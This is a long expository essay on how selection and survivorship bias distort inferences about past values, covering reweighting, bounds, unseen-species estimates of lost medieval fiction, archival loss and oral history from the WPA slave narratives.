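Reweighting gives the right answer, apart from chance error, if every group in the target population has some chance of appearing in the corpus and the people who left text resemble the rest of their group.

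Positivity is the requirement that every group has some chance of appearing. Cortes and colleagues state it as an assumption that nobody's probability of selection is zero. The labourers do not meet this requirement, and collecting more text by landowners and tradespeople would not change that.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some kinds of patient never receive a treatment. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025) explain in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* that researchers usually either keep the original question and accept a biased and noisy answer, or change the target population to one their data cover. They propose a compromise that shifts the target on only some characteristics. This still changes the question slightly unless the characteristics left alone include all those that alter the treatment's effect.

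For value inference, changing the target means reporting 55% as a finding about landowners and tradespeople only. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), a study of 2.6 billion social-media posts, takes this approach. The researchers compare rural and urban America but ask readers to treat the results as patterns in geolocated tweets, not as direct evidence about the residents. This is honest, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know about the residents.

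The other condition fails when there is within-group selection, meaning that the members of a group who left text differ from those who did not. Suppose that eight of the ten surviving tradespeople approve of tenants deferring to their landlord, although only half of all tradespeople do. This could easily happen if the landlord's estate office kept letters from friendly shopkeepers and threw the others away. The plain count is then 40 out of 50, or 80%. The reweighted figure is also 80%, because both groups of survivors approve at that rate. A researcher might take this agreement as a sign that the result is robust, but the true figure for the 300 is still 55%.

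Better records can sometimes fix this. Suppose the estate's account books show that half of the 250 tradespeople sold goods to the estate, and that all eight approving survivors did while the other two did not. Weighting suppliers and non-suppliers equally brings the tradespeople's approval back to 50%. This works if the survivors in each group are typical of that group, even though the survivors as a whole are not typical of tradespeople.

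*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows exactly when such a repair is possible. Let Y be the value a person held and X something already known about them. A researcher can recover the true relationship between X and Y from the skewed corpus alone if and only if, among people with the same X, being in the corpus is independent of Y. Otherwise, no method will work without further data or assumptions, however large the corpus is.

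Outside data can help if there is a further characteristic C, such as selling to the estate, that accounts for the remaining link between Y and S. The researcher has to observe C in the corpus and also know how common it is in the population. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C, S = 1) × P(C | X)

where the sum runs over the values of C. The first term comes from the corpus and the second from the census or account books. This is post-stratification again, and it still needs someone in the corpus for every value of C.

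Researchers can rarely check from the corpus whether C accounts for the link, so they have to know how the corpus came about. If heirs burned letters for criticising landlords, weighting by class or trade would not correct the bias, because survival depended on the opinion itself.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, applies this result to models trained on text such as Wikipedia. The proportion of people who are female hardly changes from year to year, but women in earlier periods were much less likely to have the resources and recognition that lead to a Wikipedia biography. Within Wikipedia, therefore, birth year is correlated with gender. McMilin gave the language models BERT and RoBERTa 60 sentences for each year about someone being a child or an adult in that year, with the pronoun blanked out and no other clue to gender. The models' predictions of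 "he" or "she" still shifted with the year, and larger versions showed no clear improvement.

The pattern is what McMilin's account of selection predicts, but the experiment does not prove that selection caused it. If that account is right, the model has learned a link between dates and gender that exists only because of who got into Wikipedia. McMilin considers reweighting the model's predictions after training and finds that, for sentences like these, only a weight of zero would remove the false link, which means discarding the prediction. Correcting the corpus before training is therefore better, while the information about who wrote each text is still available.

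### Why a bigger archive may not help

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled more than two million of its readers about the presidential election and predicted a sweeping victory for the candidate who lost. In *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction*, Astuti (2022) says the prediction was wrong because the readers were unlike the electorate and many of them did not reply.

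Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population, a measure of how much people differ. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between holding the opinion and being in the sample. It is close to zero in a random sample and positive when people who hold the opinion are more likely to be in the sample.

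In the district, f is 0.05, so the middle term is √(0.95 / 0.05), or 4.36. With 30.5% approval, σ is √(0.305 × 0.695), or 0.46. The plain estimate is too high by 0.435, so ρ is 0.435 / (4.36 × 0.46), or about 0.22.

Meng then asks how large a random sample would have the same average squared error. For the district the answer is about 1.1 people, so the 50 surviving authors are hardly more useful than one adult picked at random, whose answer of either 0% or 100% would have a root-mean-square error of 46 points. Reweighting reduces the error to 24.5 points, but four adults picked at random would typically do slightly better. Kish's formula gave a much higher figure of 14 because, unlike Meng's, it measures noise but not bias.

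A larger population can make researchers more confident in an equally wrong estimate. In the first section's larger district, with 5,000 surviving authors and the same 74% estimate, the archive would still be about as informative as one randomly chosen adult. But a researcher who treated the 5,000 as a random sample would report a much narrower margin of error. Meng describes this effect as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The estimate is about 7 standard errors from the truth in the original district and about 69 in the larger one, where a standard error is the typical chance error of a random sample the same size as the archive.

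Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample far less accurate than a random sample of the same size. Using a large American survey from 2016, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, instead of the 0.06 points expected from a random sample of 2.3 million.

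Meng could calculate ρ because the election revealed the true vote. Researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample alone because everyone in it was selected. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about a global COVID-19 survey and adds that errors in the outside benchmark also affect the estimate. Historians seldom have a comparable benchmark for what people valued.

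*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises the formula for covering only sampling bias, not other survey errors, and for being a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. Meng does limit the formula to trustworthy answers, so it would not cover the landowners who praised deference because people of their rank were expected to. The point about trends is also fair, since a corpus that exaggerates approval by 20 points in every decade still shows the right trend. But this holds only if the skew stays constant, and the shortage of digitised Radical newspapers changed over time.

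### A test on 2,041 American counties

Most users of reweighting never find out whether it helped, because they do not have the true values to compare their results against. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) could check in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, because they had official or survey figures for four outcomes: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Their data covered 6.06 million Twitter users, each with at least 30 posts, in 2,041 US counties.

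The team turned each county's tweets into scores on 2,000 topics and trained a model to predict the four outcomes. They tested it on counties left out of the training data. Without reweighting, the average correlation between predicted and true figures was 0.640.

To reweight the users, the researchers needed each person's age, gender, income and education. Twitter doesn't supply these, so they estimated them from the tweets. The estimates were good for age (a correlation of 0.86 with what people reported) and gender (90% correct) but much weaker for income (0.41) and education (62% correct across three categories). They then weighted each user by dividing the census share of the user's group by the group's share of the county's Twitter sample.

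Reweighting helped little and often made the predictions worse. Weighting by age reduced the average correlation from 0.640 to 0.487, and weighting by income reduced it to 0.599. Weighting by gender left it almost unchanged at 0.641, and weighting by education raised it slightly to 0.648. Every combination of characteristics that the team tried made the predictions worse, whether they used raking or a simpler method that treats the characteristics as independent.

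The researchers suspected two causes. Models that guess a person's age or income tend to pull their guesses towards the average, so the estimated make-up of the sample was wrong. Some groups in some counties also had very few users, who therefore received enormous weights. The team tried three repairs:

- Estimator redistribution stretches the estimates until their national distribution matches what surveys report about Twitter users. It raised the average for age weighting from 0.487 to 0.587, which was still worse than no weighting.
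- Adaptive binning merges neighbouring groups, such as two income brackets, until each has a minimum number of users. With a minimum of 50 and with redistribution already applied, income weighting reached 0.674.
- Informed smoothing pretends that the county has k extra users whose make-up matches the census. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a county but only 2 of its 100 users. Its weight would normally be 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. With k = 10 there are 110 users, of whom 2 + 2 = 4 are in the group, and the weight falls to 5.5.

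The best settings used all three repairs and weighted by income, with education as well for two of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation without weighting | Correlation with repaired weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease deaths | 0.753 | 0.769 |
| Suicides | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.445 | 0.542 |
| Poor or fair health | 0.746 | 0.778 |

The model explained 28.6% of the variation in life satisfaction, the outcome closest to a value, up from 18.7%, a relative gain of 53%. The average relative gain across the four outcomes was 17.8%, but most of that came from life satisfaction, and the other three gained between 4% and 9%. The true gains may be a little smaller, because the team chose the settings based on results for the same four outcomes.

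The test is an imperfect match for value inference. Giorgi and colleagues measured how well a model predicted differences between counties, and a model trained on true outcomes can learn to allow for some of the skew in its input. A historian estimating the level of approval has no such training data, so one who used guessed characteristics and tiny groups would get no warning that the weights had made the estimate worse. The repairs also cannot help when a group is entirely absent. Smoothing would give the district's labourers a finite weight, but the sample would still contain no writing by labourers to apply it to.

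### Predicting the opinions of missing groups

Some pollsters use multilevel regression with post-stratification to estimate opinion in every group, including groups with few or no respondents. They fit a statistical model of how opinion varies with characteristics such as age, income and place. They then predict opinion for each combination of these characteristics and weight each prediction by that combination's share of the population.

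*Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) uses tweets from before the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how each state would vote. A language model read the tweets and inferred each user's likely characteristics and voting intention. The researchers then predicted voting intention for 117,844 combinations of characteristics. They also corrected for people whose opinions affect whether they appear in the sample at all, which ordinary weighting cannot do. In simulations, this correction often brought the results close to those of a random sample. The state-level estimates for the real election were about as accurate as those of the poll aggregator FiveThirtyEight.

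This is good evidence that very skewed text can yield accurate estimates, but the model also used a lot of other data, including each state's results from the two previous elections and its religious and educational make-up. *PoSSUM* (2025), a later protocol for polling social-media users in this way, still assumes there will be selection effects and relies on prior knowledge to guide the model.

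In the district, approval falls from 80% among landowners to 50% among tradespeople, so a model of this kind might predict another 30-point fall, to 20%, among labourers. Its estimate for the whole district would then be 30.5%, which is exactly right, but only by luck, because nothing in the 50 texts shows that the fall continues. If labourers had seen deference as their side of a fair bargain and 70% of them had approved, the true figure would be 65.5%, and the model would still predict 30.5%.

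### Bounds

When part of the population is unobserved, a researcher can give bounds, the lowest and highest answers consistent with the evidence, instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. The calculation takes one line for each bound:

lower bound = sum over the observed groups of (population share × share who approve)

upper bound = lower bound + population share of the missing groups

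If the surviving authors are typical of their own groups, 40 landowners and 125 tradespeople approve, for a total of 165 of the district's 1,000 people. Approval across the district is then 16.5% if no labourer approves and 86.5% if all 700 do. Both the true figure of 30.5% and the misleading 74% fall within that range.

The range is always as wide as the missing share of the population, which here is 70 points. Bounds are therefore most useful when the missing group is small. If labourers had been only 5% of the district, the range would have been 5 points wide, and the researcher could have reported it with few reservations.

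Stronger assumptions give a narrower range. All of the ranges in the next table also assume that the authors wrote what they believed.

| Assumption | Approval in the district |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone whose text is lost | 3.7% to 98.7% |
| Surviving authors are typical of their groups | 16.5% to 86.5% |
| The same, and labourers approved no more than tradespeople did | 16.5% to 51.5% |
| Surviving authors are typical, and labourers' approval was within 20 points of tradespeople's | 37.5% to 65.5% |
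| Surviving authors are typical, and approval falls by the same amount at each step down in rank | 30.5% |

If researchers assume that labourers approved at no higher a rate than tradespeople, they can show that the apparent consensus of 74% is false, but not whether a narrow majority approved. This assumption rules out in advance the possibility that labourers were the more deferential group. Historians would argue about that, and the surviving texts can't settle it.

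The real gap between labourers and tradespeople in this case is 30 points, so the moderate-sounding assumption that they were within 20 points of each other is wrong. The range of 37.5% to 65.5% excludes the true answer, even though it looks more informative than the wider ranges.

Outside evidence can also narrow the range. Astuti tested how much it helps to know a population's true average and each group's chance of entering the sample. In 2,000 simulated populations, this information reduced the share of people the estimate misplaced from 19% to about 13%. But the true average usually comes from a proper survey, and nobody surveyed the district.

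A list of names could be more realistic. Suppose 210 labourers put their marks to a petition against having to defer to the landlord. If they meant it, at most 490 labourers approved of deferring, and the upper bound falls from 86.5% to 65.5%. The historian doesn't have to assume that labourers resembled anyone else, but does have to decide whether all 210 agreed with the petition or some signed because their neighbours were watching.

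## Estimating how much was lost

To calculate bounds for the district, a researcher needs to know what share of its people are missing, which a census can supply. Lost texts are harder to count. Nobody in the Middle Ages listed every romance about King Arthur, and *The Rest is Silence* (2025), a paper on music history, points out that if no other record mentions a lost item, nobody can know that it existed. Researchers can still estimate how many works have disappeared from the number of surviving works that exist in only one or two copies.

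### From rare survivors to lost works

Ecologists face the same problem when they count the species in a forest. If a survey team sees many species only once, rather than several times, it has probably missed many others. Unseen-species models use how often each species was seen to estimate how many were missed.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) applied such a model to medieval fiction in *Forgotten Books*. They treated each work, such as a particular romance, as a species, and each handwritten copy as a sighting. A work is lost when no copy is known to survive. Anne Chao, a statistician on the team, published their main model, Chao1, in 1984. Chao1 relies on f₁, the number of works that survive in exactly one copy, and f₂, the number that survive in exactly two. Alan Turing found during his wartime codebreaking that these two counts contain most of the available information about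 what a sample has missed.

The formula is easiest to derive if every work has the same prospects, with an average of m surviving copies. If each copy has a small chance of surviving, independently of the others, the Poisson distribution gives the share of works with each number of survivors:

- no copies: e⁻ᵐ
- one copy: m × e⁻ᵐ
- two copies: (m² / 2) × e⁻ᵐ

The number of works with one copy is therefore m times the number with none, f₀. The number with two copies is m/2 times the number with one, so m = 2f₂ / f₁. Hence

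f₀ = f₁ / m = f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 100 works survive, 40 of them in one copy and 20 in two. The estimated number of lost works is then 40² / (2 × 20) = 40, so there were originally about 140 works, of which 71% survive. The other 40 survivors, which exist in three or more copies, do not affect the estimate of lost works, however popular they were.

The formula gives a minimum when works had different prospects of survival, as real works did. Suppose 100 popular works leave an average of two copies each, and 1,000 obscure works leave an average of 0.1. About 918 of the 1,100 works disappear, but the formula estimates a loss of only about 219. Most of the obscure works leave no copies, so they add little to either count. Kestemont and colleagues explain that the estimate is nearly unbiased when the lost works had about the same average prospects as those that survive in one copy.

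The formula's estimate of missing books also combines those that were destroyed with those that nobody has catalogued, so it is useful to people who are still building a collection. For example, *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses unseen-species models to estimate how much Gregorian chant a large database still lacks.

### Medieval fiction in six languages

Kestemont and colleagues used existing scholarly lists to identify works of heroic and chivalric fiction, such as *Beowulf*, Irish tales and Arthurian romances, in six languages. They counted the medieval manuscripts of each work, including fragments, but left out printed copies and oral storytelling.

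They found 799 works in 3,648 documents. The formula implies about 371 lost works, so there were originally about 1,170, of which 68% survive. To estimate the number of lost documents, they calculated how many more documents would have to be found to turn up every unseen work. This was about ten times the number that survive, which puts the original total at about 40,614, of which 9% survive. Both percentages are upper limits on survival, because the method gives minimum losses.

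| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Share of works surviving | Share of documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

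The margins of error are wide, and the share of English works that survived could be anywhere from 23% to 57%. The English estimate leaves out the many romances written in medieval England in a local form of French. Counting these with the English works raises it to 51.6%. The estimates also vary with the model used, and one alternative gives a survival rate of 37% for French works. But in all the models, Irish, Icelandic and German works survived better than the rest.

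Separate estimates for the six languages add up to about 492 lost works, compared with 371 when the languages are pooled. Both figures are minimums, and the pooled one is lower because it mixes works with very different chances of survival. A researcher who pools well-preserved and badly preserved groups will usually underestimate the losses by more than one who estimates each group separately.

The 9% figure for documents is close to historians' earlier estimates, which came from checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist. They estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and 20% of expensive ones survived. The agreement is reassuring, but the catalogues come from protected collections and often omit cheap books.

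Kestemont and colleagues were surprised that Irish and Icelandic works had survived so much better than French ones. They attribute this to evenness, meaning how equally the copies were spread across the works. Suppose two literatures each have 100 works and a total of 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 10% chance of surviving. In the first, every work has ten copies, and about 35 works disappear. In the second, ten favourites have 91 copies each and the other 90 works have one each. About 81 works disappear, almost all of them from the 90.

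French literature was more like the second case. French works survive in 6.6 documents on average, compared with 2.4 for Irish works, but a slightly larger share of French works survive in only one document. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the team estimated evenness from the same counts as survival. The team's simulations suggest that populations with fewer connections between people produce more even literatures. They did not compare the simulations with real societies, because nobody knows enough about medieval populations and literacy.

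### Following the copies through time

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the species analogy leaves out time. A manuscript from 1200 and one from 1400 count as equal sightings, although the older one had two more centuries to be copied or destroyed. They propose a birth-and-death model instead and test it on French chivalric literature.

1. Each work starts as a single manuscript.
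2. Time passes in steps of three months, roughly how long a professional scribe took to copy a 200-leaf book. At each step, every existing manuscript has a probability λ of being copied and a probability μ of being lost.
3. After 250 years copying stops, as it did when chivalric tales went out of fashion, but losses continue for another 250 years.
4. The researchers simulate 10,000 works for each pair of rates and look for the pairs that best match the real manuscripts. They compare the number of surviving copies per work, the years between the oldest and youngest copy, and the shape of the family trees that scholars reconstruct from shared copying errors.

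In the best match, 0.75% to 0.95% of manuscripts are copied every three months and 0.32% to 0.44% disappear. Half of all manuscripts are gone within 40 to 60 years, and the average manuscript is copied about twice before it disappears.

With rates in the middle of these ranges, the model's formulas give an average of about 198 manuscripts per work over the whole period. About 110 of them exist when copying stops, and 2.5, just over 1% of the original 198, remain at the end. Works differ widely, however. About 44% have no copies left by the time copying stops, and another 10% lose their last copy afterwards. Across the best-fitting rates, Camps and colleagues estimate that 50% to 60% of works and about 99% of manuscripts have been lost.

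In the model, most lost works die out while people are still copying other works. Half of the lost works vanish within about 30 years. If the model is right, early readers and early luck influenced which works survived more than later disasters did.

It also explains the team's main criticism of Chao1, which overestimated the survival of works by a factor of two when they applied it to their simulated manuscripts. In the middle of the range, it would give about 90% instead of 45%, because works lost soon after they were written have almost no effect on the number surviving in one or two copies.

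Chao1 may not be wrong by the same factor for real romances, since the methods give fairly close results on the real French data, at 53.5% and 40% to 50%. Camps and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation spreads copies across works differently from the real record, in which a few works have very many copies. The simulated family trees are less lopsided than real ones, and simulated production grows steadily, while real production rose and fell with fashion, plague and war. The team takes these mismatches as signs that pure chance does not fully explain which texts survived.

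### What a count of lost works is worth

Someone studying values can use these methods to estimate how many works are missing. Suppose 70 of the 100 surviving works in the earlier example praise loyalty to one's lord. With another 40 works lost, the true share is between 50% and 79%, depending on what the lost works said. For English romances, where at least 61% of works are missing, the range would be at least 61 points wide. The counts of rare survivors don't measure what the lost works praised.

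Estimates are more useful when researchers make them separately for different kinds of work. Camps and Randon-Furling (2022) used an earlier version of the model in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* to estimate that 22% of Old French epics survive, compared with 55% of French chivalric works in general. They thought the higher figure fitted the romances better. If 100 epics and 100 romances survived, these rates would imply about 455 original epics and 182 original romances. Epics would then make up 71% of the original works, compared with 50% of the surviving ones. A researcher could use the rates to reweight the surviving texts, but would have to assume that the lost epics expressed much the same values as the surviving ones. The 22% is also uncertain because it comes from matching a simulation to a few features of the manuscripts.

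Even a surviving work may not preserve its author's values exactly. In Camps and colleagues' model, the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies is typically two generations of copying from the original. Scribes sometimes changed a text to suit their audience, so the version we have may reflect what a later scribe or customer wanted to read.

Letters and diaries are a harder case because most of them existed in only one copy. If no work survives in two copies, the formula divides by zero. A researcher could instead count letter-writers, and estimate how many have no surviving letters from the number who have one and the number who have two. But the simple version of the method assumes that each letter survives independently, and families often keep or burn a person's letters together.

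Neither method can detect views that nobody wrote down. The district's 700 labourers add nothing to the counts of works found in one copy or two, so they don't affect the estimate. For the same reason, the 1,170 works don't include medieval stories that no scribe wrote down.

### When survival depends on content

Random losses are the least misleading kind, but they can still remove minority views. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses mathematics that biologists developed for genes to study text that language models repeatedly learn from and reproduce. If k of M texts contain a rare form, and each generation copies the previous one at random, the form's expected share stays the same, but its chance of eventually disappearing is 1 − k/M. A view found in 5 of 100 texts would therefore have a 95% chance of dying out and a 5% chance of replacing all the others, even if no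 copyist preferred any view.

Losses are more misleading when they depend on what a text says or what it is for. In a lecture printed in Monumenta Germaniae Historica's *Quelleneditionen und kein Ende?* (1999), the historian Arnold Esch distinguishes the accident of transmission (*Überlieferungs-Zufall*), such as a war, fire or flood, from the chance of transmission (*Überlieferungs-Chance*), which is how likely a document is to survive given the kind of document it is. Unequal chances change the proportions of the record, and a historian may not notice. Esch thinks they do more harm than the accidents historians like to blame.

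Esch's example is the Italian city of Lucca, from which 4,000 charters survive from the twelfth century. He estimates that the city produced about 20,000 a year, based on how much a notary typically wrote and how many notaries were probably working. The survivors are almost all sales and leases of land, because owners kept them as proof of their rights. People threw away trade contracts once the deal was done. Someone inferring the values of this rich commercial city from its archive would probably overestimate how much its people cared about land and underestimate how much they cared about business.

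Esch adds that costly, unusual, disputed and disastrous things were more likely to leave a record. A historian who reads mainly about lawsuits might conclude that people were more quarrelsome than they were.

Heavy use can destroy the texts that people liked most. Kestemont (2026), in *Hoe taai zijn boeken?*, argues that most documented destruction of medieval books was for practical reasons, and that wear was probably the main reason for discarding one. Among early books printed in Venice, Camps and colleagues report losses of 73% for a collection of church law printed on parchment and 99.3% for popular chivalric tales. A copy of the law book was nearly 40 times as likely to survive as a copy of the tales. Durable parchment probably accounts for some of the difference, but anyone who judged Venetian taste by surviving copies would badly underestimate the demand for chivalric tales.

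Prestige helped books survive. Only 41% of the books in a 1487 catalogue of the dukes of Burgundy's luxury collection were lost, far less than the usual loss for ordinary manuscripts. Expensive books tended to belong to powerful people, so their higher survival rate adds to elite bias.

Censorship is the most serious problem for value inference, because censors select texts by the values in them. After the Spanish conquest, Bishop Diego de Landa promoted mass burnings of Maya books, which the conquerors regarded as pagan. Only four pre-Columbian Maya books are known today. Kestemont presents ideological destruction as the exception among documented medieval cases. This is somewhat reassuring for research on romances, but less so for research on heresy or dissent, since a text that nobody dared to copy could disappear without anyone documenting its destruction.

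Losses from a library fire are closer to random because which books burn does not depend on their contents. But a fire destroys only what the library had collected, so a fire in a monastery will destroy more theology than love stories.

Survival is closest to chance when the people who decided a text's fate paid no attention to its content. Esch gives the example of the back of a newspaper cutting, which survives only because someone wanted the article on the front. Medieval parchment sometimes survived in a similar way. Bookbinders cut up old manuscripts to strengthen the spines of new books, and someone stiffened a bishop's mitre with a piece of a Norse story collection. These fragments are still not a random sample, because binders mostly got books that their owners no longer wanted. But Camps and colleagues find that fragments of French chivalric literature are spread across works in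 much the same way as fuller manuscripts. This suggests that, within this genre, studying only the fuller manuscripts does not greatly skew the results.

Officials who keep records can also misjudge what later readers will need. The state archive in Bern has a collection called "Useless Papers", which includes interrogation records and surveys of political opinion in the districts under Bern's rule. The authorities marked these papers for disposal but put it off for so long that historians became interested in them again.

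## Oral history: asking people who left no writing

No labourer in the district of 1,000 adults left a text to reweight, but a visitor could have asked them what they thought while they were alive. Oral history is the practice of recording people's spoken accounts of the past, usually in an interview. It gives people who cannot write some chance of appearing in the corpus, which the positivity condition requires and the labourers lacked.

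Even a few interviews would help a great deal. Suppose an interviewer had picked 50 of the 700 labourers at random, and 10 of them had approved of deferring to the landlord. At that rate, about 140 of all the labourers would approve. Adding the 165 landowners and tradespeople who approve gives 30.5% for the district, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Without the interviews, the district's share could be anywhere from 16.5% to 86.5%.

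This works only if the labourers speak freely. If the interviewer is the landlord's agent and half of the 50 tell him they approve, the estimate rises to 51.5%, and the researcher can't tell from the arithmetic that it is wrong.

### Testimony and tradition

An interview can contain both first-hand testimony and oral tradition. A woman's account of her own childhood is first-hand testimony, but it has become oral tradition by the time her great-granddaughter repeats it. Jan Vansina, a historian of Africa, defined oral tradition in 1961 as spoken testimony that reports statements from beyond the present generation, according to *Theorizing Oral Tradition*, a presentation on his work. In *A Dialogical Relationship. An Approach to Oral History*, the Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli similarly distinguishes traditions, which have a settled form that a community shares and hands on, from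 a historian's oral sources, which are individual, informal accounts that come out of a conversation.

Historians disagree about how much they can learn from oral traditions. Vansina wrote *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)* in reply to W. G. Clarence-Smith, who wanted to exclude traditions because they are selective, lack firm dates and belong very much to the present. All three objections matter for value inference. People repeat the stories they find worth repeating, so traditions have a survivorship bias too. Each teller can also adjust a story to suit the listeners, as medieval scribes did. A tradition is therefore better evidence of what its present tellers value than of what their great-grandparents valued.

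First-hand testimony can be collected only while witnesses are alive. Someone who was ten when slavery ended in the United States in 1865 would have turned 95 in 1950. Historians of American slavery were just in time to interview people who had been enslaved, but nobody can interview the farmers who lived under the Song reforms.

### What a mistake can reveal

The usual objection to oral history is that people misremember. Portelli accepts that historians have to check each account against other accounts and documents, and he thinks most accounts pass. He also argues that a false memory is useful evidence if many people share it, because people work out what an event meant as they remember it. He had already argued in a 1979 article, listed by the USC Shoah Foundation, that memory and subjectivity are strengths of oral history.

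Portelli's best-known example comes from Terni, an industrial town in central Italy. In 1949 police there killed a young steelworker, Luigi Trastulli, during a protest against Italy joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed placed the death in 1953, when workers fought in the streets over mass layoffs. The shared error suggests that the layoffs mattered more to them than NATO did, and that a death in defence of their jobs made more sense to them. Portelli could draw this conclusion only because other sources gave the true date.

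Interviews can also bring up subjects that nobody had thought to record. Portelli interviewed Ada Pignotti, whose husband was among the 335 men killed by German forces in the Fosse Ardeatine massacre in Rome in 1944. They both thought the interview was over, but Portelli had left the tape running, and she mentioned that men had pestered her and the other widows for sex. Later interviews confirmed this. Portelli says he would not have found it in public archives or court records, and the widows had hardly discussed it even among themselves.

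### Who answered in the 1930s

The largest collection of testimony about slavery comes from the Federal Writers' Project, a US government program that employed out-of-work writers during the Depression. Between 1936 and 1938, its staff interviewed formerly enslaved people across the South and in several other states. They sent about 2,300 of the interviews to Washington, according to the Library of Congress essay *The WPA and the Slave Narrative Collection*.

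These interviews recorded people who were mostly missing from written sources. According to *A Collective Portrait*, an introduction to the collection, the autobiographies that former slaves published before the Civil War came disproportionately from runaways, men, craftsmen and people from the border states. The interviews do not have that skew, and they cover all the major occupations of enslaved people. Norman Yetman, who edited an early selection of them, sees little reason to think that the choice of interviewees produced a systematic bias.

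That seems too generous. Another essay from the Library of Congress, *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, says that the project reached less than 2% of surviving former slaves and apparently chose whom to interview mainly for convenience. Most Black Americans over 85 lived in the countryside, but the interviewees were overwhelmingly urban.

Coverage was also very uneven across states. The next table compares interview counts for six states, from the collection's *Appendix I*, with figures from the 1860 census.

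| State | Interviews | Share of the collection | Share of enslaved Americans in 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 677 | 31% | 3% |
| Texas | 308 | 14% | 5% |
| South Carolina | 274 | 12% | 10% |
| Georgia | 184 | 8% | 12% |
| Mississippi | 26 | 1% | 11% |
| Virginia | 15 | 1% | 12% |

The table gives the state where each interview took place, and many people interviewed in Arkansas had moved there after emancipation. To reweight the interviews to match the last column, a researcher would first have to find out from each interview where the person had been enslaved.

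Mississippi's low number has another cause. The Mississippi Department of Archives and History reports in *WPA Slave Narratives* that the project interviewed about 450 people in the state. Some spoke so bluntly about cruelty that state officials withheld their interviews, against the project's rules. Until thousands of pages turned up in the state archive in the 1970s, a historian working in Washington would have had a sample missing some of the harshest testimony.

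The interviewees' ages also limit what they could report. The average interviewee was 85, so someone of that age in 1937 had been about 13 at emancipation. Hardly anyone could describe being enslaved in middle age, or raising children whom an owner might sell.

How people were treated also affects who survives to old age. Suppose that, of 1,000 children on a group of plantations, 500 ate well and 500 ate badly, and that 10% of the well-fed children and 5% of the others lived long enough to be interviewed. Interviewers could then meet 50 people who had eaten well and 25 who had not. Even if everyone told the truth, 67% of those interviewed would report eating well, compared with 50% of the original children who did.

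Poverty in the 1930s affected memory too. Jerry Cook, a disabled man of 84, told his interviewer that he preferred freedom, but that he had plenty to eat in slavery and was having a harder time now. His answer is evidence about hunger in 1937 as well as food before 1865. A researcher who scored it as approval of slavery would be ignoring his preference for freedom.

### What interviewers and editors changed

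Most interviewers were untrained, and very few made sound recordings. They wrote up the conversations from notes or memory, and editors often removed the questions to make the result read like a continuous story. Readers of these texts can't tell which statements the interviewer prompted.

John Lomax, the folklorist who directed the work, told interviewers not to take sides or censor anything, and the Library of Congress credits him with changing only minor points of grammar. Other staff did not follow his instructions. Lee's *Discourse of Slavery* describes an Alabama appraiser who believed accounts of humane slavery but doubted accounts of conflict. Researchers later compared early drafts from Texas with the versions sent to Washington and found that most of the deleted material conflicted with white ideas about proper race relations.

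Whitwell (2020), in *No’m, I aint tellin’ no lies. It de gospel truf*, gives further examples of interviewers who doubted what they were told. Lula Cottonham Walker listed praying and singing among the reasons for whippings, and her interviewer advised the editor to cut this as preposterous. In Georgia, the Reverend W. B. Allen described slave drivers whipping people and rubbing salt and pepper into the wounds. His interviewer recorded the account but added a long note telling readers to discount it, though people from several other states had described the same kinds of violence.

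The same interviewer noted that Allen spoke excellent English, then wrote his words in dialect. Lee adds that on the surviving recordings the interviewers sometimes have stronger Southern accents than the people they interview, yet nobody spelled the interviewers' speech phonetically. The transcripts are therefore an unreliable sample of how Black Southerners spoke, and a language model trained on them would partly learn white writers' ideas of Black speech.

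### Two interviews with one woman

Project staff interviewed one woman in Charleston, South Carolina, twice. She is Susan Hamlin in one transcript and Susan Hamilton in the other. In both, she lived at 17 Henrietta Street and had earned seven dollars a month minding children, and the money went to her owner, Mr Fuller.

Jessie Butler, who was white, admits in her notes in History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave* that she let Hamlin believe the visit was from the welfare office. Butler asked whether it wasn't fair for Fuller to take Hamlin's wages, since he fed and clothed her. Hamlin agreed that it was and repeatedly called Fuller a good man. But she told Augustus Ladson, who was Black, about people having to watch whippings, women hung from ceilings and beaten until no breath was left in them, and parents and children screaming as owners sold their relatives.

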